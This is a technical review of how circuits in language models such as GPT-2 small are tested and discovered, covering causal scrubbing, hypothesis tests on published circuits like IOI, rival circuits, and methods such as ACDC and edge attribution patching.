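They also tested the textbook account of induction heads on a two-layer attention-only model, using ordinary web text selected so that induction would often help. The account recovered only 35% of the performance. Three changes raised this to 86%: letting the head match on three consecutive tokens, letting its queries and values use what the first layer had written at the current position as well as the token itself, and treating separately three first-layer heads that attend to repeats of the current token.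 The original account was partly right but left out most of what made the head useful on real text, and a test of which heads belong to the circuit would not have revealed this.

A false hypothesis can still pass causal scrubbing, because the method cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. In the IOI sentences, the name that occurs twice is always the subject of the second clause, so a head that detects subjects would pass as one that detects repeated names. The method also requires other inputs that match exactly on the relevant step, and for a very specific step the dataset may contain none. Redwood Research give the negative name movers as an example of components that can mislead this test too. A hypothesis that ignores them removes their harmful effect, and that removal can make up for other omissions.

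They suggest an adversarial version for such cases, in which an opponent can add detail to the hypothesis wherever this changes the scrubbed model's performance most. If the original hypothesis missed an important mechanism, the opponent can add it and show that the earlier score was misleading. Wang and colleagues' greedy search for completeness is similar, but it can only vary which heads are removed.

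### Hypothesis tests on six published circuits

A faithfulness score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) developed statistical tests that provide a comparison and applied them to six circuits. Two were built into compiled Tracr models. The other four were reference circuits: IOI and the date-range task (usually called greater-than) in GPT-2 small, docstring completion in a four-layer model, and induction in a two-layer model.

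Three of the tests are strict:

- Equivalence: the circuit should score higher than the full model on about half of the examples and lower on the other half. Shi and colleagues allow a deviation of 10 percentage points.
- Independence: after one removes the circuit, the scores of what is left should be statistically unrelated to those of the full model. If they are still related, some of the relevant information lies outside the circuit.
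- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a useless one. To get useless connections for comparison, they add a random path to the circuit and remove one of the new connections. A connection counts as unnecessary if removing it does not have a larger effect than 90% of these comparisons.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
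| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The docstring entry is unclear because the paper's main results list the circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its connections differ significantly from useless ones.

The equivalence test ignores the size of the difference between the circuit's score and the model's. A circuit that scored slightly below the model on every example would therefore fail, while one that scored far above it on half of the examples and far below it on the rest would pass. The circuits that failed all beat the model on well under half of the examples: 24% for IOI, 10% for docstring, 7% for greater-than and 3% for induction.

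Passing the independence test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a pass only means that the test found no relationship. The induction dataset has just 40 sequences, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the test misses a real relationship.

In minimality tests by Shi and colleagues, about 20% of the labelled connections in the IOI circuit and 50% of those in the greater-than circuit could be removed without much effect on faithfulness. This is compatible with the finding by Wang and colleagues that every IOI head has some effect, because the tests differed. Wang and colleagues could remove other parts of the circuit before showing that a head mattered, whereas Shi and colleagues removed each connection from the intact circuit. A backup head can easily pass the first test and fail the second. Wang and colleagues also tested heads rather than connections,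 and a head can matter even if some of its labelled connections do not.

Two other, more flexible tests compare a circuit with 100 random circuits built from random paths through the model. The published circuits did much better on these tests. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and the docstring and induction circuits beat random circuits containing 30%. The original researchers clearly did not pick arbitrary parts of the model, even if some individual labels are wrong.

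The other flexible test compares the damage from removing the published circuit with the damage from removing a random circuit of the same size. All four reference circuits passed when the random circuits were drawn only from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit failed when they could be drawn from anywhere in the model.

Oddly, for IOI and greater-than, removing the circuit also changed the output more than removing the entire model did, though only with resample ablation. In IOI, replacing every activation with those from a three-name sentence should leave the model with little preference between the two original names, so the logit difference should be near zero. Removing only the circuit leaves other components running on the original sentence, and these may push the difference below zero, further from its normal value. Shi and colleagues suspect an artefact of the dataset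 and conclude that the damage caused by removing a circuit cannot establish its quality on its own.

The induction circuit shows how much the result depends on the test. It passes two of three strict tests, yet the full model does better on 97% of the examples. Seth and colleagues built their 2026 library, CircuitKIT, to report six complementary diagnostics instead of one faithfulness score, in response to evidence that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. Reporting several scores makes such disagreements visible, but a researcher still has to decide which score matches the claim about the circuit.

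### Guarantees over a continuous range of inputs

All of these tests use a finite sample of prompts, so a circuit could pass them and still fail on a slightly different input. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use neural network verification to rule out such failures within a stated range of inputs. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's output stays within given limits for every input in that range.

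They define two guarantees about the match between circuit and model. With input robustness, the experimenter fixes the replacement values outside the circuit, and the guarantee is that

‖C(z) − M(z)‖ ≤ δ

for every input z within a distance ε of the chosen examples. Here δ is the largest difference that the experimenter will accept. With patching robustness, the examples stay fixed and the replacement values vary. The circuit must stay within δ of the model for every set of outside activations that some input in the region can produce. This replaces the usual choice between zero, mean and resample ablation with a whole range of values.

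To check the first guarantee, Hadad and colleagues attach a copy of the circuit to the full model, give both the same input, and have the verifier bound the difference between their outputs. To check the second, they give the copy and the model separate inputs, and the components outside the circuit take their activations from the model's run.

They also distinguish four meanings of "minimal" with a toy model that has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. Component 1 outputs x₂. Components 2 and 3 each output x₁. Components 4 and 5 each output x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Component 6 always outputs 0. The model combines all six outputs with XOR. Components 2 and 3 cancel each other, as do 4 and 5, so the result is x₂.

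| Type of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the components breaks the circuit | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | 1, 2, 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | 2, 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller faithful circuit exists | 1 |

Removing one component at a time can miss redundant pairs, such as components 2 and 3. Removing either one breaks the circuit, so each looks essential, but removing both does not, because they cancel each other out. Shi and colleagues' minimality test considers single connections, so it could not detect such a pair.

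Hadad and colleagues ran their experiments on vision models commonly used as verification benchmarks, not on language models. They report much stronger robustness than standard discovery methods achieve, and found that even infinitesimal changes could make circuits found by sampling unfaithful.

Applying the method to the IOI circuit would be difficult. Verifiers can give exact answers for networks made of piecewise linear functions, but GPT-2's attention and MLPs use smooth curves, so a verifier would have to work with approximate bounds. The algorithm that guarantees a locally minimal circuit may also need a number of checks proportional to the square of the number of components. For the roughly 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, that is on the order of a billion checks, each requiring a proof. Finally, a guarantee for a small region around the vector for "John" would apply almost entirely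 to points that correspond to no word. "Mary" may lie well outside that region, in which case the guarantee would not cover the change of name that matters for the task.

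## Checking whether another circuit would do as well

Giving a head a yes-or-no label means assuming that there is only one circuit. If two different sets of heads both reproduce the behaviour, head 9.9 may belong to one and not the other, and neither label would be wrong. Tests of faithfulness, completeness and minimality are mostly run on one proposed circuit at a time, so a circuit can do well on them even when another is equally good, and finding the other one requires a separate search.

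### Every circuit in a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for every rival circuit in networks small enough to search exhaustively. These networks are MLPs rather than transformers, and their circuits consist of single neurons and the connections between them. The main example learned to compute XOR and has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

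The researchers deleted everything outside each candidate circuit and found 85 that still computed XOR without error.

They then tried to interpret the neurons of each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit. For example, suppose a neuron outputs 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if it counts as "on" above 0.3, and AND if it counts as "on" above 0.7. Both readings fit every input, but they imply different functions for the later neurons, so the number of possible interpretations multiplies from layer to layer.

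One can also start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. For example, XOR can be computed as (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), or as (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a). Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions. They replaced the activations of the neurons assigned to an intermediate step with those from another input, and checked whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

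The median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had only one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

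The figure of 85 probably overstates the number of meaningfully different circuits, because adding one idle connection to a circuit counts as a new circuit, and the test doesn't check whether the network fails once the circuit is removed. Méloux and colleagues reply that preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation in their experiments. They also see no good reason to reject a quite different explanation just because it uses one more node. They think stricter criteria might help, such as requiring a causal justification for each component that an explanation leaves out. The many interpretations of a single circuit are harder to dismiss, because they all involve the same neurons.

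### Searching again with different prompts

Every subset of a language model's edges is a candidate circuit, so there are too many to list. Researchers instead repeat a search under slightly different conditions and compare the results. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG).

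Patching every edge separately is slow, so edge attribution patching estimates the effect of each patch as

(a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a,

where a is an activation on the clean prompt, a′ is the same activation on the corrupted prompt, and L is the metric. This assumes that the metric changes in a straight line between the two. EAP-IG makes the estimate less dependent on that assumption by averaging the gradient over several steps between the clean and corrupted inputs. A greedy search then assembles high-scoring edges into a circuit.

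The researchers compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They ran the method on GPT-2 small and two Llama models with a billion parameters each. The tasks were IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement.

| Change to the prompts | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resample the same prompts with replacement | 0.561 | 0.440 |
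| Generate new prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrase the prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. The last row leaves out subject–verb agreement because the researchers did not write paraphrases for it, so the row's lower error may partly reflect the choice of tasks. The first row is surprising because two resamples of one dataset share many prompts, so one would expect their circuits to be more similar than those from two entirely new datasets.

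Changing the search settings also changed the circuits. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, seven combinations of settings produced circuits of 3 to 12 edges, and their overlap with the most typical of the seven ranged from 0.071 to 1. However, all seven are poor explanations of the model, because they disagreed with it on 69% to 82% of prompts. The circuits for GPT-2 small had lower errors, so they are better evidence that real alternatives exist. Their overlaps tended to cluster around several values, which suggests that the search can find any of a few distinct solutions.

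### Two IOI circuits that share 96 edges

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, set out to find rival circuits on purpose. They mostly study what they call sheaves, which are circuits that must do the task with every other edge set to zero. Their search learns a score for each edge by minimising

L = L_fidelity + λ_s · L_sparsity + λ_c · L_complete + λ_o · L_overlap.

The first three terms reward a circuit that does the task, uses few edges and leaves out nothing important. The last term penalises any edge that an earlier search chose, which pushes each new search towards a different circuit.

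For IOI in GPT-2 small, this produced one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Each scored the right name above the wrong one on every test sentence. The two circuits shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen, Jin and colleagues describe this as close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. They found similar pairs for eight other tasks, with overlaps of 5% to 11%.

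These figures cast less doubt on the head labels than they seem to, because much of the difference between the two circuits is in how their components are connected. The circuits share many more heads and MLPs than edges.

Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that both circuits are present and active when the model runs normally, unlike backup heads, but one of their results makes this doubtful. Deleting the first circuit from the model leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, about the level of guessing. If the second circuit were an independent route, the model should have kept working. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

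Some evidence suggests that shared edges matter a great deal. After 20 searches with the overlap penalty, 11 edges appeared in every circuit. That is 0.15% of all the edges used, which Chen, Jin and colleagues call negligible. But 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, and the 11 edges alone were enough for over 90% accuracy.

They then reduced the 11 edges to three, which run from the input to the first MLP, then to the value input of head 10.7, then to the output. This chain alone gave the right name 86.7% of the time, which is odd because 10.7 is a negative name mover.

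Zero ablation probably explains it. No edge reaches the head's query or key, so these are the same at every position and the head spreads its attention evenly over the sentence. The head lowers the logit of each name it attends to, and "John" occurs twice, so the logit of "John" falls further than that of "Mary". The chain therefore gets the right answer from how often each name occurs, in a state that the intact model is never in. If this is right, the chain passes the test for a sheaf but is little evidence of how GPT-2 small normally does the task.

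Chen, Jin and colleagues also argue that none of the three edges is indispensable. When they forbade these edges, their search found no good circuit for IOI as a whole, but it succeeded when they searched separately for sentences where the right name comes first and sentences where it comes second. Each of those tasks is easier than IOI. If the right name always comes first, a circuit can copy the first name without detecting which one repeats.

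### What the proof assumes

Chen, Jin and colleagues also offer a proof that a task can have two faithful circuits with little overlap. The proof assumes that each edge adds a fixed contribution to the model's final scores, and it ignores layer normalisation. A circuit's effect is then the sum of its edges' contributions, written as a list of numbers with one entry for each score on each prompt.

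By the pigeonhole principle, if there are more possible circuits than distinguishable sums, two circuits must have nearly the same sum. If enough circuits share nearly the same sum, two of them will barely overlap. Both circuits give the same answers as the full model if the model's top answer always leads by at least γ and each circuit shifts every score by less than γ/2.

A rough calculation suggests that the counting step covers very few prompts. In this part of the proof, each head and each MLP contributes one edge, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges. There are about 3 × 10²⁹ ways to choose 26 of them. If the tolerance for a match equals the largest possible contribution of a single edge, the proof's formula allows 53 distinguishable values for each score. Since 53¹⁷ is about 2 × 10²⁹, a match is guaranteed for at most 17 scores, such as the logit differences on 17 prompts. Requiring little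 overlap makes the condition even harder to meet. Matching circuits may still exist on a normal IOI dataset, but the count does not guarantee them.

The counting step also shows only that the two circuits match each other, so the proof has to assume separately that they match the full model. The formal theorem also assumes that a matching pair with little overlap exists. It therefore describes what follows if a model has such a pair, and only experiments can show that a given model does.

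The number of rival circuits seems to depend on what a circuit has to reproduce. Chen, Jin and colleagues used another search method on IOI. When they required circuits only to choose the right name, the least similar pair had an overlap of 0.064. The lowest overlap rose to 0.340 when circuits had to match the model's whole output distribution.

The circuit found can still vary when the target and settings stay the same. ACDC, the search algorithm built by Conmy and colleagues, tests the heads of a layer in numerical order, although the numbering is arbitrary. When Chen, Jin and colleagues shuffled that order on IOI, only 174 of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in all of them.

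### Do different circuits do the same thing?

Two studies seem to disagree about whether such differences matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits with different edges carried out the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) found that the circuits it examined were not interchangeable.

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
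|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models, 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters | GPT-2 small |
| Main task | Copying a word from earlier in the prompt | IOI |
| What varied | How common the words in the prompts are | Seven choices made by the analyst |
| Search and ablation | The same throughout the main experiment | Several of each |
| Typical overlap | 0.37 to 0.79, depending on the model | 0.04 |

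In the copying task, each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten distractors, and then the same five words again. The model should continue with the target. Bayat Makou and colleagues divided words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each model, which gave 75 circuits.

Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands (0.385 versus 0.366 in the largest model). Someone looking only at the edges might conclude that the model handles rare and common words differently.

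To test whether the edges found in only one condition were specialised, Bayat Makou and colleagues added them to the edges found in all five. Specialised edges should mainly help with their own kind of word. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and by 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by 1 point.

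They also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or use a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. In six models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other in these models, so the transfer test can distinguish very different routes. It might still miss a difference between two ways of copying.

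Some of their other evidence is weaker. They swapped each model's internal state at the last token between prompts from different bands, and every model except the smallest then gave the inserted state's answer at least 94% of the time. But these figures come from late layers, such as layer 21 of 24, where the state may already contain the answer. The swap shows that the model represents the answer the same way across bands, but it shows less about how the model found the answer.

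The circuits are also not fully interchangeable in the largest model. Circuits found with rarer words got 92.1% of the prompts with more common words right, but circuits found with more common words got only 71.7% of the prompts with rarer words right. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger number of edges in the rare-word circuits. In their smaller study of subject–verb agreement, edges again transferred well between frequency bands, but the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

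Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would report the same thing about the same model. The study was motivated by the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Mahale varied the discovery objective, ablation, corrupted prompts, metric, size threshold, prompt template and random sample of prompts, taking every option from published code. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit.

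Mahale turned each circuit into a short statement about where the behaviour happens and how many components it involves. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers (41.1% of circuits), and the next placed it in the late layers (28.5%). The metric was the most influential choice, but even when two combinations used the same metric, their statements differed 59.4% of the time.

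Much of this is due to circuit size. A third of the circuits had only ten edges, while others had as many as 10,000. If a ten-edge circuit lies entirely inside a circuit of 1,000 edges, their overlap is only 0.01, even though they don't conflict. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and considered only the layers, the statements differed for 27.1% of pairs, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The discovered circuits therefore contain information about where the behaviour happens, but not enough for two analysts to agree reliably.

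Mahale argues that the circuits do not merely use different edges for the same work. The evidence is Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Mahale reports a kappa of 0.015, so the circuits agreed hardly more often than chance would predict.

Bayat Makou and colleagues did not measure the same thing, so this result may not contradict theirs. In their four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed about 78% to 93% of the time on whether a prompt came out right. These circuits were right on roughly 87% to 96% of prompts, and circuits that accurate would agree on about 77% to 91% even if their errors were unrelated. Their kappa might be low as well. A low kappa can mean that two circuits do different things, or that both usually succeed but fail on different prompts.

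The two studies also set different standards for a circuit. In the four larger models, every circuit from Bayat Makou and colleagues kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy when run alone. About half of Mahale's circuits qualified through comprehensiveness, which measures how much removing the circuit hurts performance. A circuit can pass that test without being able to do the task alone. Only 877 of the 7,561 qualified through sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works by itself.

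Both conclusions can therefore hold within their own limits. If one fixed procedure finds different edges for two sets of prompts, each circuit must be tested on the other set before inferring two mechanisms. This matters when comparing circuits across tasks or models by counting shared edges. Mahale's results support a separate warning that a statement about "the IOI circuit" depends heavily on how the analyst found that circuit. They do not show that GPT-2 small has thousands of separate mechanisms for IOI, and Mahale makes no claim about other models or tasks.

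### Reporting how often a head is selected

One response is to replace the yes-or-no label with a selection frequency. Run the search R times on resampled prompts and report, for each head h,

f(h) = (number of circuits that contain h) / R.

A head that appears in 18 of 20 circuits gets a value of 0.9. Similarly, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard recommend that researchers report how much circuits vary under resampling, and suggest describing a distribution over circuits instead of looking for a single true one.

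Results from Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that how often an edge is selected is informative. Between 57% and 82% of the edges found in all five conditions, depending on the model, also appeared in all three repeated searches, compared with 1% of the edges found in only one condition. Keeping only the edges that most repeats selected raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

But keeping only the components that every search selects would be a mistake. In the largest model, the edges found in all five conditions recovered 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, while those found in at least three recovered almost all of it. When several routes work, a search may find a different one each time, so a useful edge can be absent from some of the circuits.

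This makes an intermediate frequency ambiguous. Suppose heads A and B can each do the same job, and every search keeps exactly one of them. Each may then have a frequency of 0.5, the same as a head that the search includes half the time because of noise. Reporting how often pairs of heads appear together would distinguish these cases, because A and B would never appear in the same circuit.

The frequency with which repeated searches select a head also needs a baseline. Mahale found that a random set of 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small touches all 156 heads and MLPs. If a head counts as selected whenever any of its edges is, nearly every head will have a frequency close to 1 when the circuits are large. It is fairer to compare each head's frequency with its frequency in random circuits of the same size. Even with that baseline, repeated searches can't correct an error that the method makes every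 time.

### Labelling functions or limiting the claim

Another response is to label functions and treat the heads that perform them as partly interchangeable. For IOI, the claim might be that some late heads copy the unrepeated name to the output. A researcher could defend this claim without deciding whether head 11.2 is a backup head. A discovery method could then get credit for finding any head that performs the function, instead of losing points for each one it misses.

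The copying task provides some support for this. The edges varied from search to search, but in the largest Pythia model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head were in the part shared by every condition. The familiar account, in which previous token heads feed induction heads, was more stable than the exact list of edges.

However, function labels may not be unique either. In the XOR network, hundreds of interpretations were consistent with one circuit. A function label therefore needs its own test, such as an interchange intervention, but both XOR algorithms passed it perfectly. More varied inputs can rule out some interpretations, but may still leave more than one.

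The most modest option is to claim a circuit only relative to fixed experimental choices. Head 9.9, for example, would belong to the IOI circuit under mean ablation, with averages from three-name sentences, logit difference as the metric and a stated threshold. This makes some apparent contradictions easier to understand. Head 10.7 can produce the right name when nearly everything else is set to zero, but work against it when the rest of the model is running.

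A circuit may hold only under the ablation used to find it. Bayat Makou and colleagues found their circuits with resample ablation. When they switched to mean ablation, the edges shared by all five conditions could no longer do the task in models of 410 million parameters or more. A label from one ablation may therefore be a poor standard for a method that uses another. Even with the ablation fixed, other choices remain arbitrary, such as the order in which ACDC tests the heads. A researcher can limit the claim to a named ablation and metric and also report how often a head was selected, for example that head 9.9 appeared in 18 of 20 searches with the head order shuffled each time.

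## Scoring a circuit discovery method

Researchers first judged circuit discovery methods by how well they recovered published circuits. To find which connections matter, the main methods test them directly, estimate their effects from gradients, or train a mask that switches parts of the model on and off.

### Testing each connection in turn

ACDC automates the patching that Wang and colleagues did by hand. Conmy and colleagues start with the model's full graph G and remove connections until a smaller graph H is left. The search works like this:

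1. Start at the output and move back towards the input, one component at a time.
2. For each connection into the current component, replace what it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt. Leave all earlier removals in place.
3. Measure how much this raises the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of H.
4. If the rise is smaller than a threshold τ, remove the connection permanently. Otherwise restore it.

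In symbols, the search drops a connection e if

D(G ‖ H without e) − D(G ‖ H) < τ.

A higher threshold τ gives a smaller circuit. Each test starts from the already pruned graph, so thousands of removals that each change behaviour by slightly less than τ can add up to a large change.

The search has to run the model at least once for every connection. For IOI in GPT-2 small, one search took eight minutes on a data-centre GPU when each head had a single input. Some searches that gave each head separate query, key and value inputs, and kept more than a tenth of the connections, took several hours.

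### Estimating every effect from gradients

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these tests with an estimate, edge attribution patching (EAP). For a connection from component u to component v, the score is

(z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L,

where z_u and z′_u are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇_v L is the gradient of the metric with respect to the input of v. One forward pass on each prompt gives the outputs, and one backward pass on the clean prompt gives the gradients. These three passes are enough to score all of GPT-2 small's 32,000 or so connections on a pair of prompts. Syed and colleagues average the scores over many pairs and keep the connections with the largest absolute values.

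EAP's straight-line assumption fails on a toy OR gate from Conmy and colleagues,

C = 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y),

where x and y are both 1 on the clean prompt. A small change in either input leaves C at 1, so both gradients are zero and both inputs score zero. KL divergence causes the same problem for a whole model. It is at its minimum when nothing has been patched, so its gradient is zero everywhere and EAP cannot use it.

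Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this with EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over m blends of the clean input embeddings z and the corrupted ones z′:

(z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∇_v L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)), for k = 1 to m.

In the OR gate, suppose x and y rise together from 0 to 1. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so with many steps each input gets a score of about one half. The true effect of patching a single input is zero, so this score is a worse estimate of that effect than EAP's zero, but it does find both inputs.

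Hanna and colleagues used five steps, which makes EAP-IG about five times slower than EAP, and found that three steps worked nearly as well. A simpler version, which averages the gradients at the clean and corrupted prompts, matched EAP-IG on five of their six tasks.

If a circuit keeps only the highest-scoring connections, some of its heads may have no route to the output. Hanna and colleagues avoid this by starting at the output and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring connection that leads into a component already in the circuit.

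### Learning a mask

Subnetwork probing gives each component a mask value between 0 and 1. Conmy and colleagues adapted it from a technique that Cao, Sanh and Rush published in 2021. If a component's clean activation is a, its corrupted activation is a′ and its mask value is w, the model runs with

w · a + (1 − w) · a′.

Training adjusts the mask values but keeps the model's weights fixed. It minimizes the KL divergence from the full model plus a constant λ times a penalty for circuit size, so raising λ makes the circuit smaller. After training, each mask value is rounded to 0 or 1, and the components at 1 form the circuit.

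This version masks components, so it treats every connection between two surviving components as part of the circuit. A review by Bayat Makou and colleagues describes later methods, such as Edge Pruning and DiscoGP, that also learn masks over the model's graph. Training all the mask values together does not solve the OR problem, because the size penalty favours keeping only one of two redundant inputs. On the toy OR gate, subnetwork probing found one input and added several parts that did not belong.

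### From a ranking to a score

Suppose a method ranks the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, 26 of which have a "yes" label for IOI, and its top 26 contains 20 of them:

| | Labelled "yes" | Labelled "no" |
|---|---|---|
| In the method's top 26 | 20 | 6 |
| Outside it | 6 | 112 |

Precision is the share of selected heads that have a "yes" label, here 20/26, or 77%. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of "yes" heads that the method selected. It is also 77% here because the method selected 26 heads and there are 26 "yes" heads. The false positive rate is the share of "no" heads that the method selected, here 6/118, or 5%. Choosing 26 of the 144 heads at random would find about 5 "yes" heads (26 × 26/144), so 20 is far better than chance.

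These figures depend on cutting the list at 26 heads. The AUROC avoids choosing a single cut-off. It is the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate as the cut-off moves down the whole ranking. In the example, it can be as high as 0.99, if the six wrong heads are at the bottom of the top 26 and the six missed heads come immediately after them. It can be as low as 0.73 if the wrong heads are at the very top of the ranking and the missed heads are at the very end.

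A low false positive rate can be misleading when positives are rare. Conmy and colleagues' version of the IOI circuit has 1,041 connections out of about 32,000. A method with the same rates as above would find about 800 of them but also select nearly 1,600 wrong ones. Its precision would be about a third, although its position on the curve would be the same.

Each run of ACDC or subnetwork probing produces one circuit, not a ranking, which complicates calculating the area under the ROC curve. Conmy and colleagues ran both methods at many settings and joined the resulting points with pessimistic steps, which assume no improvement between one point and the next. Under this rule, a method that performs at chance can score below 0.5. For example, a single run that selects half of the positives and half of the negatives has an area of 0.25.

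### ACDC on published circuits

Conmy and colleagues compared the methods on three reference circuits, using resample ablation. They also included head importance scoring, an older pruning method that in their adapted form is close to attribution patching on components. The AUROC for connections was:

| Task | Metric used in the search | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
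| IOI | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| IOI | Logit difference | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Greater-than | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Greater-than | Probability difference | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Docstring | Logit difference | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |

ACDC ranks first on all three tasks under KL divergence, but on only one under the task's own metric. Changing the ablation from corrupted activations to zeros lowers ACDC's IOI score under KL divergence from 0.869 to 0.539, although zeros let it recover two compiled circuits perfectly.

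In the paper's best-known result, on the greater-than task, ACDC selected 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. These connections covered all five types of component in the published circuit. The precision is impressive, since 68 random connections would include fewer than one from the reference circuit on average. But the reference circuit, in the form Conmy and colleagues used, has 262 connections, so this run found only about a quarter of them.

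It also used probability difference, the metric on which ACDC had an AUROC of only 0.461. The two results are compatible because one strict threshold can return a small set with no errors while looser thresholds do badly. The pessimistic steps lower the area further. But the 68 connections come from one well-chosen setting, and someone studying a new task would have no labels to help choose it.

On IOI, one ACDC run returned nine heads, all on Wang and colleagues' list, but missed the negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10. When Conmy and colleagues lowered the threshold, the search found them but also returned heads not on the list, such as 9.2 and 11.11. A search that used logit difference never found the negative name movers at any threshold, because removing them raises the logit difference, which looks like an improvement.

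The docstring result shows a more basic problem with AUROC. A method scores higher for recovering the reference circuit, even though that circuit does the task badly, and lower for including other connections that may be needed to do it well. The reference circuit has 37 connections, and running it alone gives a mean logit difference of −1.6, compared with 0.48 for the full model, so on average a wrong argument name gets a higher logit than the correct one. ACDC found a very similar circuit of 34 connections, with a logit difference of −1.7. At a lower threshold it found one with 258 connections and a logit difference of 0.58, much closer to the full model's, but at least 221 of those connections count as false positives because they are not in the reference circuit.

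### Attribution patching against ACDC

Syed and colleagues tested EAP on the same three tasks. It had the highest AUROC on two, and ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third. EAP also takes far less compute than ACDC, though Syed and colleagues overstate the difference by saying that the number of passes ACDC needs grows exponentially with the number of components. ACDC tests each connection once, and the number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components.

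EAP's success is hard to explain by the accuracy of its estimates. On the docstring model, its scores correlated only weakly with the effects measured by patching (R² = 0.27). Some of the largest errors occurred where the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope exaggerated the total effect. EAP can still rank connections well if its errors rarely place important ones below unimportant ones. Noisy labels may also make a more accurate method look worse. The comparison can't separate these explanations. Syed and colleagues got better results on the docstring task by using EAP to discard most connections and then running ACDC on the rest.

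EAP's errors can affect individual labels. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reports that EAP understates the effect of head 4.11, one of the two previous token heads in the IOI circuit, by a factor of 4.4 on IOI. A strict cut-off could easily exclude this head. The paper's correction adds a second-order term to account for how the gradient changes as the activation moves. In one comparison on the greater-than task, the correction raised the overlap with the top five heads found by actual patching from 70.1% to 83.2%.

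*Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of why language models make mistakes with balanced parentheses, tried edge attribution patching in preliminary work, but the approximation did not produce reasonably faithful circuits. The researchers used activation patching instead and restricted the search to heads to save compute.

### High overlap with no faithfulness

Hanna and colleagues tested whether a circuit that overlaps with the published one also reproduces the model's behaviour. For IOI, they took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the reference circuit's nodes. Its faithfulness was 0%, meaning it did no better than the model does on fully corrupted prompts. The corresponding circuit for greater-than was 51% faithful.

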